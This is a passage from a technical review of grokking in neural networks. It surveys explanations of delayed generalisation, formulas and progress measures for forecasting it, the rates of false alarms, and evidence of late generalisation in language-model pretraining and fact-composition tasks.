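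Kumar and colleagues controlled the length of this gap with a single number, α, that multiplies the network's output. When α is large, tiny changes in the weights are enough to fit the data, so the network stays lazy for longer, while a small α means the features have to change from the beginning. By adjusting α without changing the size of the starting weights, they could lengthen the delay or remove it, both in digit recognition and in a small transformer doing modular addition. They argue that large starting weights produced grokking in the earlier experiments because such weights are one of several ways to make a network lazy.

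Another of their experiments shows that whether and when a network generalises depends on how well the task suits it. They kept the inputs and the type of network the same, changed only the labels, and ranked the possible sets of labels by how well they suited the network's random starting features. With the best-suited set, training and test loss fell together. With the 70th-ranked set, the network grokked, and with the 100th, it never generalised from that amount of data.

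This is encouraging for prediction because researchers can calculate the match before training begins. But they need the correct answers to do so, and they can only use the result to predict roughly what kind of curve to expect, not when the rise will come. Kumar and colleagues say they don't have a precise formula for how much data or training time the transition takes.

The lazy-to-rich account and the weight-decay accounts may well be compatible. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes a fast stage, in which the network reaches the lazy solution, and a slow stage, in which it drifts towards the rich one. It treats weight decay as triggering or speeding up the drift, since the transition tends to come later and less sharply without it. That would explain why weight decay helps so much even though it isn't strictly necessary. However, *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning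 Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still calls the causal relationship between weight norm and late generalisation unclear.

The lazy-to-rich account suggests that grokking results from a badly chosen starting point. *Position* (2025) draws this conclusion explicitly and recommends starting the network in the rich regime instead of training it for a very long time until it gets there.

### A proof for a very simple model

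All these accounts rest mainly on experiments, and for several years nobody had proved that grokking must occur in any particular setting. A full proof has to show that the model fits its training data early, keeps failing on new data for a long time, and eventually succeeds on new data. Earlier proofs each left out at least one of these. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) say in *To Grok Grokking* that theirs is the first to cover all three.

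They prove it for ridge regression, a standard statistical method that fits a linear formula to data while penalising large weights. Suppose the formula has 1,000 weights and there are 100 training examples. The examples can correct the weights in only 100 independent directions, and training does this quickly. The other 900 directions make no difference to the training examples, so nothing in the data ever corrects them. They keep their random starting values, and these spoil the answers to new questions. Only weight decay removes them, by multiplying them at each step by

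1 − ηλ

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each optimisation step, and λ is the strength of the weight decay.

When the weight decay λ is small, it barely affects the time to fit the training data, but the time to generalise is proportional to 1/λ. In the standard experiment (1,000 weights, 100 examples, η = 1 and λ = 0.0001), the formula implies that test loss can't fall to the target of 0.01 before about step 12,000. With a tenth of the weight decay, the earliest possible step is about 120,000. The measured times followed the formula closely.

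In the simplest case they analyse, where the right answer is always zero, test loss falls by roughly the same tiny percentage at every step after the early fitting stage, so the long wait involves no sudden change. Anyone who plots the loss on a logarithmic scale will see a nearly straight line and can work out when it will reach a given threshold. The model seems to improve late only because people have chosen a threshold that takes a long time to reach.

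Xu and colleagues conclude that grokking is a consequence of specific training conditions and that people can amplify or remove it by tuning. Their proof supports this for ridge regression. But a linear model can't develop new features or circuits, so the proof leaves out what many researchers think happens in real networks. There is still no proof for the transition from lazy to rich training or for data with wrong labels. Their evidence for two-layer networks is experimental but promising, since the delay responded to each setting in much the same way as in their theory.

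### The same curve with the opposite remedy

*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) analyses a model where weight decay plays almost the opposite role. Each example has a label of +1 or −1. One input always reveals the label, but its signal has a faint strength ε of, say, 0.01. The other inputs are random noise.

With 360 noisy inputs and 400 examples, some combination of the noise will match most of the training labels by coincidence, and the model finds it quickly. The model learns to use the informative input much more slowly. That input's weight is the product of two adjustable numbers that both start small, and each grows at a rate that depends on the size of the other, so the weight grows very slowly at first. The time this takes is roughly proportional to 1/ε, so halving the signal doubles the delay.

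The model can grok without weight decay, and too much weight decay prevents it from reaching the target accuracy of 95% on new examples. With a signal of 0.01, weight decay of 0.001 was enough to keep it below the target, but with a signal of 0.1, it reached the target at every level of weight decay shown.

An engineer who sees high training accuracy and poor test accuracy might therefore need to raise weight decay if the problem resembles ridge regression, or lower it if the problem resembles this one. The accuracy curves can look much the same in both cases. Engineers can control grokking, but this depends on knowing what causes the delay as well as recognising the pattern.

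If there are more noisy inputs than examples, the model can fit every training label using coincidences alone. No error then remains from which it could learn to use the informative input, and test accuracy ends up at chance. So 360 noisy inputs lead to late success, while 500 would lead to permanent failure. Gning and Dohmatob know the number of noisy inputs because they built the data, but people working with real data usually don't know which inputs are noise.

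### Forecasting the delay in advance

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, try to predict the delay while a network is still training. Their law resembles the Omnigrok formula:

delay ≈ (1/γ) · ln(V_mem / V_post)

V_mem is the squared weight norm when the network has memorised its training data, V_post is the squared norm after it generalises, and γ is the rate at which the weights shrink at each step. A forecaster can measure V_mem directly. Truong and colleagues estimate the other two by tracking the shrinking weights for about 100 steps after memorisation and fitting a curve that levels off.

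The researchers tried the method on 60 networks learning addition modulo 97. The predictions were wrong by 34.6% on average, and every one was within a factor of two of the true delay. In 57 of the 60 cases the prediction was too long, so a simple correction would probably remove much of the error. The method makes its prediction before test accuracy rises, which contradicts the claim that nobody can foresee the jump. However, the experiment shows this only for modular addition, on networks trained with settings that the researchers already knew well.

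The law holds less well when the settings change. The table shows the results of varying weight decay, with ten networks at each level.

| Weight decay | Networks that generalised late | Average step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 of 10 | – |
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | – |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 |
| 1.0 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 |
| 2.0 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 |
| 5.0 | 0 of 10 | – |

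Between 0.1 and 1.0, less weight decay means a later rise, but a tenfold cut made the rise only about six times later. Truong and colleagues say that changes in the weight norms fully explain the shortfall, but the norms in their results would imply a factor of about 8.5, which explains only part of it. Some of the rest may come from the steps the networks spent memorising, which the average includes but the law doesn't cover.

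The learning rate is a bigger problem for the law, which implies that cutting the rate to a twentieth should make the delay about 20 times longer. In their experiments, the average step at which networks generalised rose from 840 to about 100,000, an increase of nearly 120 times. They suggest that the learning rate also affects the norms, which is plausible. But a forecaster using the law would have stopped waiting for generalisation far too early.

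The zeros at the top of the table also need care, because those networks may have been grokking very slowly when the experiment ended. Truong and colleagues describe weight decay of 0.01 or less as a regime without grokking, but they trained those networks for only 15,000 steps. If the ratio of the norms was similar to that in the successful runs, their law would put the rise at around step 200,000 for a weight decay of 0.01.

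The zero at the bottom is more convincing, because very strong weight decay keeps the weights too small for the network to memorise. The network therefore has no memorised solution to move away from.

### Identical settings, different outcomes

Two networks with identical settings can behave differently because they start from different random weights. A number called the seed fixes these random choices, and researchers repeat an experiment with several seeds to see how much the results depend on chance.

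When conditions strongly favour grokking, the seed affects only the timing. In Truong and colleagues' experiments, all ten networks generalised at each weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0. Across their 60 forecasting runs, the standard deviation of the delay was about 19% of its average. No formula that uses only the settings can predict the delay much more accurately than that, although one that also uses measurements from the individual run might.

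Near the edge of the favourable range, the random seed can determine whether a network generalises at all. At a weight decay of 2.0, three of ten networks generalised. At the lowest learning rate, four of five did so within the 200,000 steps allowed. Varma and colleagues relied on similar random variation to find semi-grokking. They trained many networks on datasets slightly above the critical size, expecting the two circuits to be evenly matched in a few of them.

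They suspect the variation arises because many different circuits can carry out the same rule, some more efficiently than others, and the starting weights determine which one training finds. If so, each network has its own critical dataset size, and the published figure is only a typical value. A developer who trains a single network on a dataset near that size can't learn much from another team's result at the same settings. This is a serious limitation for large models, which are far too expensive to train ten times.

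We also know less from small networks about how long generalisation lasts than about how long it takes to arrive. Truong and colleagues trained five of their networks for another 5,000 steps after they had grokked, and saw no sign of a return to memorising. But 5,000 steps is short compared with the delays in some of these experiments, and ungrokking shows that a change in the training data can completely reverse the process.

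### What a forecaster could have known

Someone who has trained several small transformers on addition modulo 97 can predict quite a lot about training one on addition modulo 101. They can say with some confidence that it will generalise, and soon after it has memorised the training data they can estimate the delay to within about a factor of two. They can shorten the delay with more data or, within limits, more weight decay, and can probably avoid the late rise altogether. The second premise of the argument, that nobody can foresee the jump, is therefore false for familiar tasks like this one.

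The delay is much harder to predict for an unfamiliar task, because every formula for it contains a quantity that depends on the solution the network hasn't found yet. In Omnigrok this is w_c, the weight norm at which the network generalises, and in Gning and Dohmatob's model it is the strength of the informative signal. Researchers can measure these quantities after a network has generalised or build them into the data, but neither is possible for a new problem.

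Truong and colleagues' method appears to avoid this by estimating the final norm from the way the weights are shrinking. But it could predict a time for a jump that never comes. A table of random answers has no rule to find, yet weight decay would presumably still shrink the weights for a while after memorisation, as the network found a way to store the answers with smaller weights, and the fitted curve would still level off somewhere. The method includes a check that warns against waiting if the weights are unlikely to shrink much, but large shrinkage doesn't prove that there is a rule.

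The existence of a rule is also not enough to show that a network will generalise. The tables for division and x³ + xy² + y both come from short formulas. At step 50,000, the division network had near-perfect training accuracy but could answer hardly any new questions, and the networks training on x³ + xy² + y looked the same by accuracy. The division network would generalise with further training, while the others had shown no sign of doing so when their runs ended. Telling such cases apart before accuracy on new questions rises requires other measurements, such as measurements of the circuits forming inside the network.

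## Can measurements inside the network show the jump coming?

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked inside a network for signs that generalisation was approaching. They trained a small transformer on addition modulo 113, worked out how the finished network computed its answers, and went back through the training run to see when that method had appeared.

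The network trained on 30% of the addition table for 40,000 epochs, each a single optimisation step on the whole training set. It soon got every training example right but generalised only after about 10,000 epochs.

### Adding by rotation

The finished network adds numbers by treating them as rotations, rather like turning the hand of a clock. At frequency k, each unit turns the hand by k/113 of a full circle. The network turns the hand by a and then by b. To test a possible answer c, it turns the hand back by c and takes the cosine of the angle that remains. The cosine is 1 if the hand is back where it started, and lower otherwise. This network does the same at five frequencies and adds up the results:

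score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113), for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

The network outputs the answer with the highest score. It gives the five waves slightly different weights, but this example weights them equally for simplicity. The sum 50 + 80 is 130, or 17 modulo 113. For answer 17, the remaining angle is zero at every frequency, so each cosine is 1 and the score is 5. For answer 18, the cosines are 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97, so the score is about −2.

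The network needs several frequencies because a single one barely separates the correct answer from some wrong ones. With only frequency 14, answer 25 would score 0.998, almost the same as the correct answer. With all five frequencies, answer 25 scores about 1.4 out of 5, because the waves all peak together only at the correct answer.

Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by deleting frequencies from the network's output, which gave unusually strong evidence about what a neural network is doing. Deleting any of the five key frequencies raised the loss considerably, while deleting any other frequency did no harm. Deleting everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%.

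### The circuit forms before the jump

After identifying the five key frequencies, Nanda and colleagues defined two progress measures to track them in earlier checkpoints. Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the key frequencies are kept in its output, so it falls as the rotation method improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when the key frequencies are removed, so it is low while the network relies on memorised answers and rises as it comes to rely on rotation.

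The two measures divide the run into three phases.

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | falls | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | flat | flat | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

For 8,000 epochs, the network gradually switched from memory to rotation, but the ordinary loss curves showed almost no sign of it. The memorised part of the network helped on training examples but added noise on new ones, which drowned out the rotation circuit and kept test loss high. Weight decay then removed the memorised part, since the rotation circuit could do the same job with smaller weights. The visible jump came during this removal, when most of the rotation circuit had already formed.

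Nanda and colleagues conclude that grokking is not a sudden shift, which is right about the learning but less so about the behaviour. Their modular addition network went through a long hidden build-up, then became good at new sums within a fairly short time. This jump was real, because test loss also dropped suddenly, and test loss can register small improvements. Other cases of grokking may be less sudden even in behaviour. *Grokking in Linear Estimators* (Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai, 2023) shows that in simple linear networks the sharp rise can be merely an artefact of the accuracy measure.

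### Knowing what to look for

Restricted and excluded loss could not have warned anyone during that run, because both depend on the five frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues identified from the finished network. They acknowledge that they have no general way to predict when such a jump will happen. Their measures also apply to only one task and took a lot of manual work to find.

Someone training a second network on modular addition would know to look for waves, but that alone may not give much warning. Nanda and colleagues also measured how strongly the weights concentrated on a few frequencies, without choosing the frequencies in advance. This concentration rose sharply only during cleanup, when the jump was already visible.

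Multiplication shows how easily an observer can miss a pattern inside a network by putting the numbers in the wrong order. Modulo 7, the successive powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. If we count positions in this list from zero, 2 is at position 2 and 6 is at position 3. Their product is 12, or 5 modulo 7, which is at position 5, the sum of 2 and 3. Multiplying numbers therefore means adding their positions in this list, so a network can multiply with the same kind of waves that it uses for addition. Those waves look scrambled when the numbers are in the usual order of 1, 2, 3 and so on.

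Sivasankar (2026), in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, tested this on 60 networks learning multiplication modulo 59, 97 or 113. The measure, synchronisation, is based on how many of a network's internal units share the same strongest wave. In 59 of the 60 networks, synchronisation reached a fixed threshold and stayed there earlier with the numbers in power order than in any other order. With the same data in the usual order, synchronisation reached the threshold and stayed there before grokking in only 2 networks.

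A fixed threshold favours the power order, because even untrained networks score higher in it. Sivasankar therefore repeated the test, requiring an equal rise from each starting level. The power order still reached that rise first in at least 16 of the 20 networks for each prime. An observer who didn't know about the power order would usually have concluded from the same network activity that nothing had happened yet.

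### Alarms that don't need the algorithm

Several researchers have looked for warning signs that don't depend on understanding the network's method. Two of these signs concern whether a network will grok at all, which couldn't be predicted from accuracy for the networks stuck on x³ + xy² + y. Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, found that certain slow oscillations in the first few epochs of the learning curve indicate that a network will grok if trained for long enough. *Less is More* (2025) uses the local dimension of a network's representations, which is roughly the number of directions in which nearby representations differ. On modular addition, this dimension drops significantly in the runs that grok. It can be computed from the training examples alone, which helps when test data are scarce.

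Other signals are meant to show that the jump is approaching. Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, uses the network's internal representations of held-out examples, just before the final layer turns them into answers. Examples with the same correct answer form a group. The signal is the ratio

ILDR = average squared distance between group centres / average squared distance of examples from their own centre

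The ratio rises as the groups tighten and move apart. An alarm goes off when it exceeds 2.5 times its value at step 3,000.

Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, measures how much the order of training updates matters. Xu updates two identical copies of a network, one on batch A and then batch B, the other on B and then A. The "commutator defect" is the distance between their resulting weights, scaled by the sizes of the updates. An alarm goes off when the defect exceeds both 20 and ten times its early level. Xu tested this on SCAN, where a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into actions, and on a task where the network tracks how deeply brackets are nested.

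The table compares the lead times, meaning the number of steps between the alarm and grokking.

| Signal | Task | Networks that grokked | Lead in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILDR (Golwala) | Multiplication modulo 97 | 8 | 500 to 1,300, average 950 |
| Commutator defect (Xu) | SCAN | 12 | 800 to 112,000; no alarm in one run |
| Commutator defect (Xu) | Nested brackets | 15 | 200 to 65,000 |
| Synchronisation in power order (Sivasankar) | Multiplication modulo 59, 97 and 113 | 60 | Averages of 1,960, 1,237 and 405; some alarms came late or never |

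These figures look encouraging, but a lead is much easier to obtain than it sounds.

### What a lead is worth

Memorisation comes before grokking by definition, so it is also an early warning. In Sivasankar's experiments, which covered nine tasks and 179 networks that grokked, memorisation came earlier on average than synchronisation in every task. But it isn't a forecast of grokking, because many networks memorise their training data and never generalise.

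A useful alarm should also help people estimate when the jump will come, but synchronisation did this badly. Networks that synchronised early were only slightly more likely to grok early. The pooled rank correlation was 0.18, where 1 would mean a perfect match in order and 0 no relationship. In eight of the nine tasks, the gap between synchronisation and grokking varied more from network to network than the grokking step itself, so someone who knew the typical grokking step would have predicted the jump better by ignoring the alarm. Sivasankar had presented synchronisation as a cause and a predictor of grokking in an earlier version of this paper, but withdrew both claims after rerunning the experiments.

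Xu's results have a similar problem, though Xu is more optimistic about them. Two SCAN networks with the same learning rate set off the alarm at step 1,500, but one grokked at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000. Across all the SCAN runs, the alarm came between steps 700 and 3,000 and grokking between steps 1,700 and 115,000, so the alarm mostly shows that training has got past its opening stage.

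Xu fits a formula to the SCAN leads, where t is the step at which the network groks:

lead ≈ 0.149 × t^1.18

Xu takes the exponent above 1 as a sign that the warning becomes proportionally longer in slower runs. But an alarm that went off at step 900 in every run would also give an exponent above 1, about 1.18 between the fastest and slowest SCAN runs. Using the formula also requires knowing t, which is what a forecaster is trying to predict. For the slowest run, the formula gives a lead of about 140,000 steps, but that network grokked at step 115,000, so the alarm would have had to go off before training began.

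ILDR's lead is more consistent, but it is measured to the point where test accuracy reaches 95%, and accuracy begins rising well before that. Golwala tested five networks 200 steps after the alarm. Three already got 31% to 37% of new examples right, one got 99%, and only one was still as low as 7%. Random guessing would get about 1%. For most of these networks, the ordinary accuracy curve would have given a warning at about the same time. ILDR also needs labelled held-out examples, so anyone who can compute it can compute test accuracy and test loss too.

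Golwala found no lead when the network trained on 40% or 50% of the table, and suggests that with plenty of data the internal change and the jump happen together. That may be true, but we can't tell from these runs. The alarm compares ILDR with its value at step 3,000, and the networks grokked at steps 3,000 and 3,100, so it had almost no chance to go off in time.

### Using an alarm to steer training

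Even an imprecise alarm could help with control if developers can act on it. When Golwala cut weight decay to a tenth as soon as the ILDR alarm went off, the average grokking step rose from 5,567 to 16,267 across three networks. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth stopped two of the three from grokking before the run ended at step 20,000. Golwala takes this as suggestive evidence that ILDR tracks a condition behind generalisation. But less weight decay generally means a longer delay, so the same cut might have delayed grokking without the alarm. A fair test would make the cut at a random time in some runs.

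Xu's interventions target the signal more directly. Suppressing the updates that Xu links to the defect delayed or prevented grokking in all three kinds of task, including earlier experiments on modular arithmetic. Amplifying the defect had less consistent effects. A single large push made the bracket network grok about 50% sooner but stopped the SCAN network from grokking within the time allowed, and amplification made no difference in modular arithmetic. The defect therefore probably has something to do with the cause of grokking, which makes it more interesting scientifically but doesn't make the alarm any better at predicting when grokking will happen.

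### False alarms

An alarm that goes off in every run can't predict which networks will generalise. To measure false alarms, researchers need networks that never generalise, and most of these experiments have few or none. Golwala did not test for false alarms. Xu reports no false positives in six control runs without weight decay, but the reason given is that none of them grokked. That doesn't rule out false alarms, which are alarms in runs that don't grok, and Xu doesn't say how many of the six runs set off the alarm. In Xu's earlier work on modular arithmetic, the curvature that the defect measures grew 30–50-fold even in networks that never grokked, well past the tenfold threshold that forms part of the alarm rule.

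Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, takes false alarms much more seriously. This preprint by a single researcher first examines 466 grokking runs, and many of the results are discouraging. In the arithmetic runs, no signal could keep false alarms to 5% or less. Some networks had formed the right internal structure but couldn't generalise, and these showed stronger signs of progress than networks that were about to succeed. Another signal seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning but failed on new runs; it had mostly been detecting the experimenter's interventions.

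Howe had more success with a different ability in small language models: induction, or continuing a repeated pattern. If "A B" appeared earlier in a text and "A" appears again, the model predicts "B". Earlier research had found that a simpler circuit, which looks at the previous word or symbol, forms first. Howe trained 30 networks that differed only in their random seeds, and they learned induction between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The simpler circuit crossed its threshold a median of 975 steps before the jump, and the networks crossed that threshold in almost the same order as they learned induction (rank correlation 0.977).

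Training loss ranked the networks equally well but gave only 50 steps of notice, so it was detecting a jump already in progress. Howe used the circuit to calibrate a forecast window about 300 steps wide on half the networks, and the window contained the jump for all 15 of the others. The same rule, fixed in advance, worked for all 10 networks with a new configuration and for 9 of 10 trained on a new artificial language.

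Howe also built networks that could not learn induction, either because their training text had no repetition or because they had only one layer. None of the first 15 set off the alarm. Howe then designed a language in which looking at the previous symbol was useful even without induction, and all ten networks trained on it that couldn't learn induction set off the alarm. Requiring an early sign of the behaviour as well as the circuit removed these false alarms.

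Halving the learning rate more than doubled the 975-step gap between the alarm and the jump. The ratio between the two steps stayed roughly constant, with the jump coming at about 1.19 times the step of the alarm. This ratio predicted all five jumps in a further test at a new learning rate.

This is the best evidence here that people can forecast a jump in an individual run. But it covers one ability in tiny networks, and Howe registered the predictions in a public code repository rather than with an outside body. The forecast also depended on years of earlier work on induction, which had already identified the circuit to watch.

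### Measuring too early

Measurements taken just after a network has generalised can also be misleading. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, audits a common measure called effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions a network uses to represent its inputs. A low effective rank suggests a simple solution. Researchers sometimes measure effective rank when test accuracy rises and treat the result as a property of the finished network.

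Truong found that the rank keeps falling long after the jump. In simple networks learning arithmetic modulo 59, the rank at the jump was three to five times its final value, and the fall took at least another 10,000 steps. In a transformer, it was 1.3 to 1.5 times the final value. In one comparison, two groups of networks had similar ranks when they generalised, at 46 and 48. With more training, the first group's rank fell only to 42, while the second's fell to 12.

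The audit concerns descriptions of the network after the jump, so it doesn't refute ILDR or the commutator defect. But it does show that an evaluator can't assume a network has stabilised just because its accuracy has. The audit cites lead times from a version of Sivasankar's paper that has since been replaced, but its own results don't depend on them.

A warning sign may not transfer from one kind of network to another. Truong found that 87% of the fall in rank happened before grokking in a transformer without layer normalisation, a common step that rescales a network's internal values. Adding only layer normalisation reduced this to 25%. So falling rank might work as an early sign in the first network, but would mostly be a late one in the second. Truong used few seeds for this comparison, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Xu found a similar difference with a measure of how far the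 weights move along a single direction during training. It began to fall 2,300 steps before grokking in a bracket network, but was still rising after grokking in SCAN.

### Predictable in principle

The modular addition jump was arguably predictable in principle. The weights held signs of it for thousands of epochs beforehand, and an observer with the right measure could have seen them. Nanda and colleagues present their work as a proof of concept and hope that researchers can automate the analysis or find measures that work for any task.

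Critics reply that nobody knows the right measure for most abilities. Even Howe, whose forecasts have been the most successful, says that most capabilities of concern have no known precursor. Developers also train a model only once, so they can't calibrate an alarm on 30 runs with different random seeds. Jeffares and van der Schaar doubt more broadly whether results from such simplified tasks carry over to realistic training.

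These positions are mostly compatible. Howe did foresee some jumps, but for an ability that nobody has studied inside a network, no alarm yet has a known false-alarm rate, and developers shouldn't plan as if one did. Howe's most practical suggestion is to deliberately build networks that can't learn the ability, for example by removing the training data it depends on, and check whether the alarm still goes off. Developers could at least start with small models.

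Restricted loss and Howe's circuit signal each track a particular ability, so someone has to think of that ability before they can watch for it. The commutator defect can be measured without choosing an ability first, but it doesn't show which ability is coming. This doesn't matter when a network is learning only to add. But a large language model is learning thousands of things at once, and a warning that doesn't identify the ability would give a safety team very little to act on.

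## Whether late generalisation occurs in language models

Networks that grok usually train on the same small dataset many times. The addition network that Nanda and colleagues analysed was trained on each of its examples 40,000 times. In pre-training, the first stage of its training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text, and it trains on most of that text about once. Grokking on toy tasks therefore doesn't show that language models grok too.

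If a model sees each text only once, its loss on the next batch is effectively a test loss, because it hasn't trained on that batch yet, so training and test loss should stay close. Nanda and colleagues found this in small transformers trained on random data that never repeated. An ability could still appear suddenly, but both losses would fall at the same time, with no long period of perfect memorisation beforehand.

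Training on the same data repeatedly recreates the conditions for grokking. Developers may reuse scarce, high-quality text several times, and fine-tuning often uses a small dataset. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts the same problems many times, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward.

Size alone doesn't seem to prevent grokking. Ootani (*Small Enough to Know Everything*, 2026) trained transformers with 12,000, 1 million and 50 million weights on tiny arithmetic tables, using the same settings for each. All three sizes grokked the simplest tables, but the median epoch at which grokking began rose from 700 to 900 to 2,300 as the networks grew. When the two inputs used conflicting codes for the same numbers, 7 of 12 small networks grokked within 15,000 epochs, compared with 2 of 12 medium ones and none of the largest. The study increased the size of the networks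 but not the tasks, so it tested only half of the step to language models.

### Ten checkpoints of a real pre-training run

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for late generalisation in OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion weights. They took ten evenly spaced checkpoints and tested each on maths, programming, common sense and specialist knowledge. They also measured the model's loss on 10,000 pieces of its training data from each domain. They counted a piece as memorised once its loss fell below a low threshold and stayed close to its final value.

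They report "local grokking", in which the loss on a group of training texts settles first and the model gets related questions right some time later. They did not find grokking across the model as a whole. The loss on different texts settled at different times, and most test scores did not rise at the same moment. Maths and programming scores began to improve steadily only after the model had memorised many more samples than common-sense questions required. Within maths, texts whose loss settled later also had a longer delay before the model got related questions right.

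The word "memorised" is questionable here. OLMoE trained on its data roughly once, so the loss on a text can settle before the model has trained on that text, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. A low loss on a text the model has never trained on is already a form of generalisation. Memorisation, the first stage of grokking, may therefore not have happened.

The sharp jumps in their charts also come partly from how they sorted the questions. They grouped questions by the checkpoint at which the model's answers became consistently right, and plotted each group's accuracy. Suppose a model learns 100 questions at a steady rate of ten per checkpoint. Its overall accuracy rises in a straight line, but its accuracy on the ten questions it learned at checkpoint 7 jumps to 100% there. The delays are more informative than the jumps, because the sorting doesn't force the questions to come after the training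 texts. But the delays depend on how well the researchers matched texts to questions by similarity of meaning.

Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) raise another objection in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*. Li and colleagues briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions before testing it, so it's unclear how much of the late improvement came from pre-training. Li and colleagues had already said that the tuning was light and that changing its size did not affect their results.

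Their most useful idea may be a new candidate progress measure. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, so each layer contains many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few for each token. After the loss had settled, different texts came to use more similar sequences of experts. This similarity tracked benchmark scores closely, with absolute correlations of 0.93 to 0.98, whereas training loss tracked them poorly. Anyone with the checkpoints can compute the similarity without running a benchmark. However, these correlations come from fewer than ten checkpoints, and almost any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate strongly over so few points. They also compare the measure with scores at the same checkpoint, so they don't show that it can forecast a gain.

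### Grammar in small language models

Muckatira and colleagues tried to recreate the usual split between training and test examples inside pre-training. They trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million weights on ordinary web text for 2,000 steps. Every 100 steps, they tested the models on pairs of sentences, one grammatical ("Raymond is selling this sketch") and one not ("Raymond is selling this sketches"). A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

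For each pair, they picked out the short phrase that contains the grammatical point, here "this sketch" or "this sketches". A pair counted as exposed if either version appeared word for word in the web text, and as unexposed otherwise. They measured how much later the unexposed pairs reached 80% accuracy than the exposed pairs. To check that the lag wasn't an accident of group size, they compared it with the lags from 1,000 random splits.

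The table gives the results for the 60-million-weight model, which they trained three times with different random seeds.

| Grammatical test | Lag in steps | Runs with a significant lag |
|---|---|---|
| "This" or "these" with a noun, first set | 100–500 | 2 of 3 |
| "This" or "these" with a noun, second set | 0 | 0 of 3 |
| Subject and verb, first set | 300–500 | 3 of 3 |
| Subject and verb, second set | 300–900 | 2 of 2 |
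| Irregular past participles | 500–600 | 3 of 3 |
| "There is soon to be", not "there is willing to be" | 400–500 | 3 of 3 |

The third run is missing from the second subject–verb set because the unexposed pairs never reached 80%.

These lags are real, but very different from the one in the division run. A model that knew 60% of the answers and guessed the rest would score 80% on a two-way choice, so the models were still far from fitting the exposed examples perfectly at the point from which the lag was measured. The lags also lasted only hundreds of steps, whereas the division network took hundreds of thousands.

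The cause of the lag is also uncertain. Phrases found on the web tend to contain common words, and a model may learn the grammar of common words sooner whether or not it has seen the exact phrase. The random splits don't rule this out, because they mix common and rare words in both groups. Muckatira and colleagues also counted a pair as exposed if its phrase appeared at any point in the 2,000 steps, even if the model could already judge the pair by then. And as they note, an unexposed pair doesn't involve new grammar, since the model will have seen the same rule in other sentences.

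We also cannot tell from this how common such lags are. The benchmark has 67 sets of sentence pairs, and the researchers chose six where a transition was measurable. They then left the set with no lag out of their main analysis, though they do report it.

Training loss fell smoothly throughout, while different grammatical abilities improved at different times. This result matters most for forecasting, and it doesn't depend on the exposed and unexposed groups. On most of the tests, the difference in log-probability between the two sentences rose over the same steps as accuracy. Because that score is continuous, the improvements weren't just an effect of counting right and wrong answers. A developer could have dated them by running the grammar tests at each checkpoint, but not from the training loss. Muckatira and colleagues suggest that developers could use such tests to decide when to change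 the mix of training data.

### Combining facts

The clearest case of strict grokking outside arithmetic comes from Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*. They trained an 8-layer network from scratch, using the same design as GPT-2, on invented facts about 2,000 entities, with 20 facts for each. These had the form "Barack's wife is Michelle" or "Michelle was born in 1964". The network also saw some combined facts, such as "Barack's wife was born in 1964", and had to work out others without writing down any intermediate steps.

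By about step 14,000, the network got more than 99% of its training facts right but had never scored above 9.2% on new combinations. Its accuracy on the new combinations became almost perfect after about 50 times as much training, so the result fully meets the definition.

Wang and colleagues explain the delay by how many facts the network has to store. Suppose there are A basic facts, and the training data include φ combined facts for each of them. Then

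memorising everything takes (1 + φ)A stored facts

combining facts in two steps takes at most 2A

The two-step method must store the basic facts twice, once in the lower layers to get from Barack to Michelle and again in the upper layers to get from Michelle to 1964. In the main experiment φ was 7.2, so memorising took more than four times as much storage, and weight decay gradually favoured the two-step method.

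A higher φ should therefore shorten the delay, and it did. At φ = 18, the network got 96.7% of new combinations right before it had finished fitting its training data, so the delay disappeared. Adding more entities while keeping φ fixed made no real difference. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence against a critical dataset size and propose a critical data distribution instead. The two ideas seem compatible, though, because extra examples in an addition table make only memorising harder, while extra entities here make both methods harder, so neither gains an advantage.

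Wang and colleagues set aside 5% of the basic facts, which the network learned individually but never saw in a combination. Even after 2 million training steps, it couldn't combine them. Training had never required the upper layers to store these facts, so the network couldn't look them up there for the second step of the reasoning. On a different task, comparing two people's ages, the network did eventually succeed with such facts, because it could look up both ages in the same layers. How far late generalisation reaches therefore depends on how the network stores facts, which an accuracy curve doesn't show.

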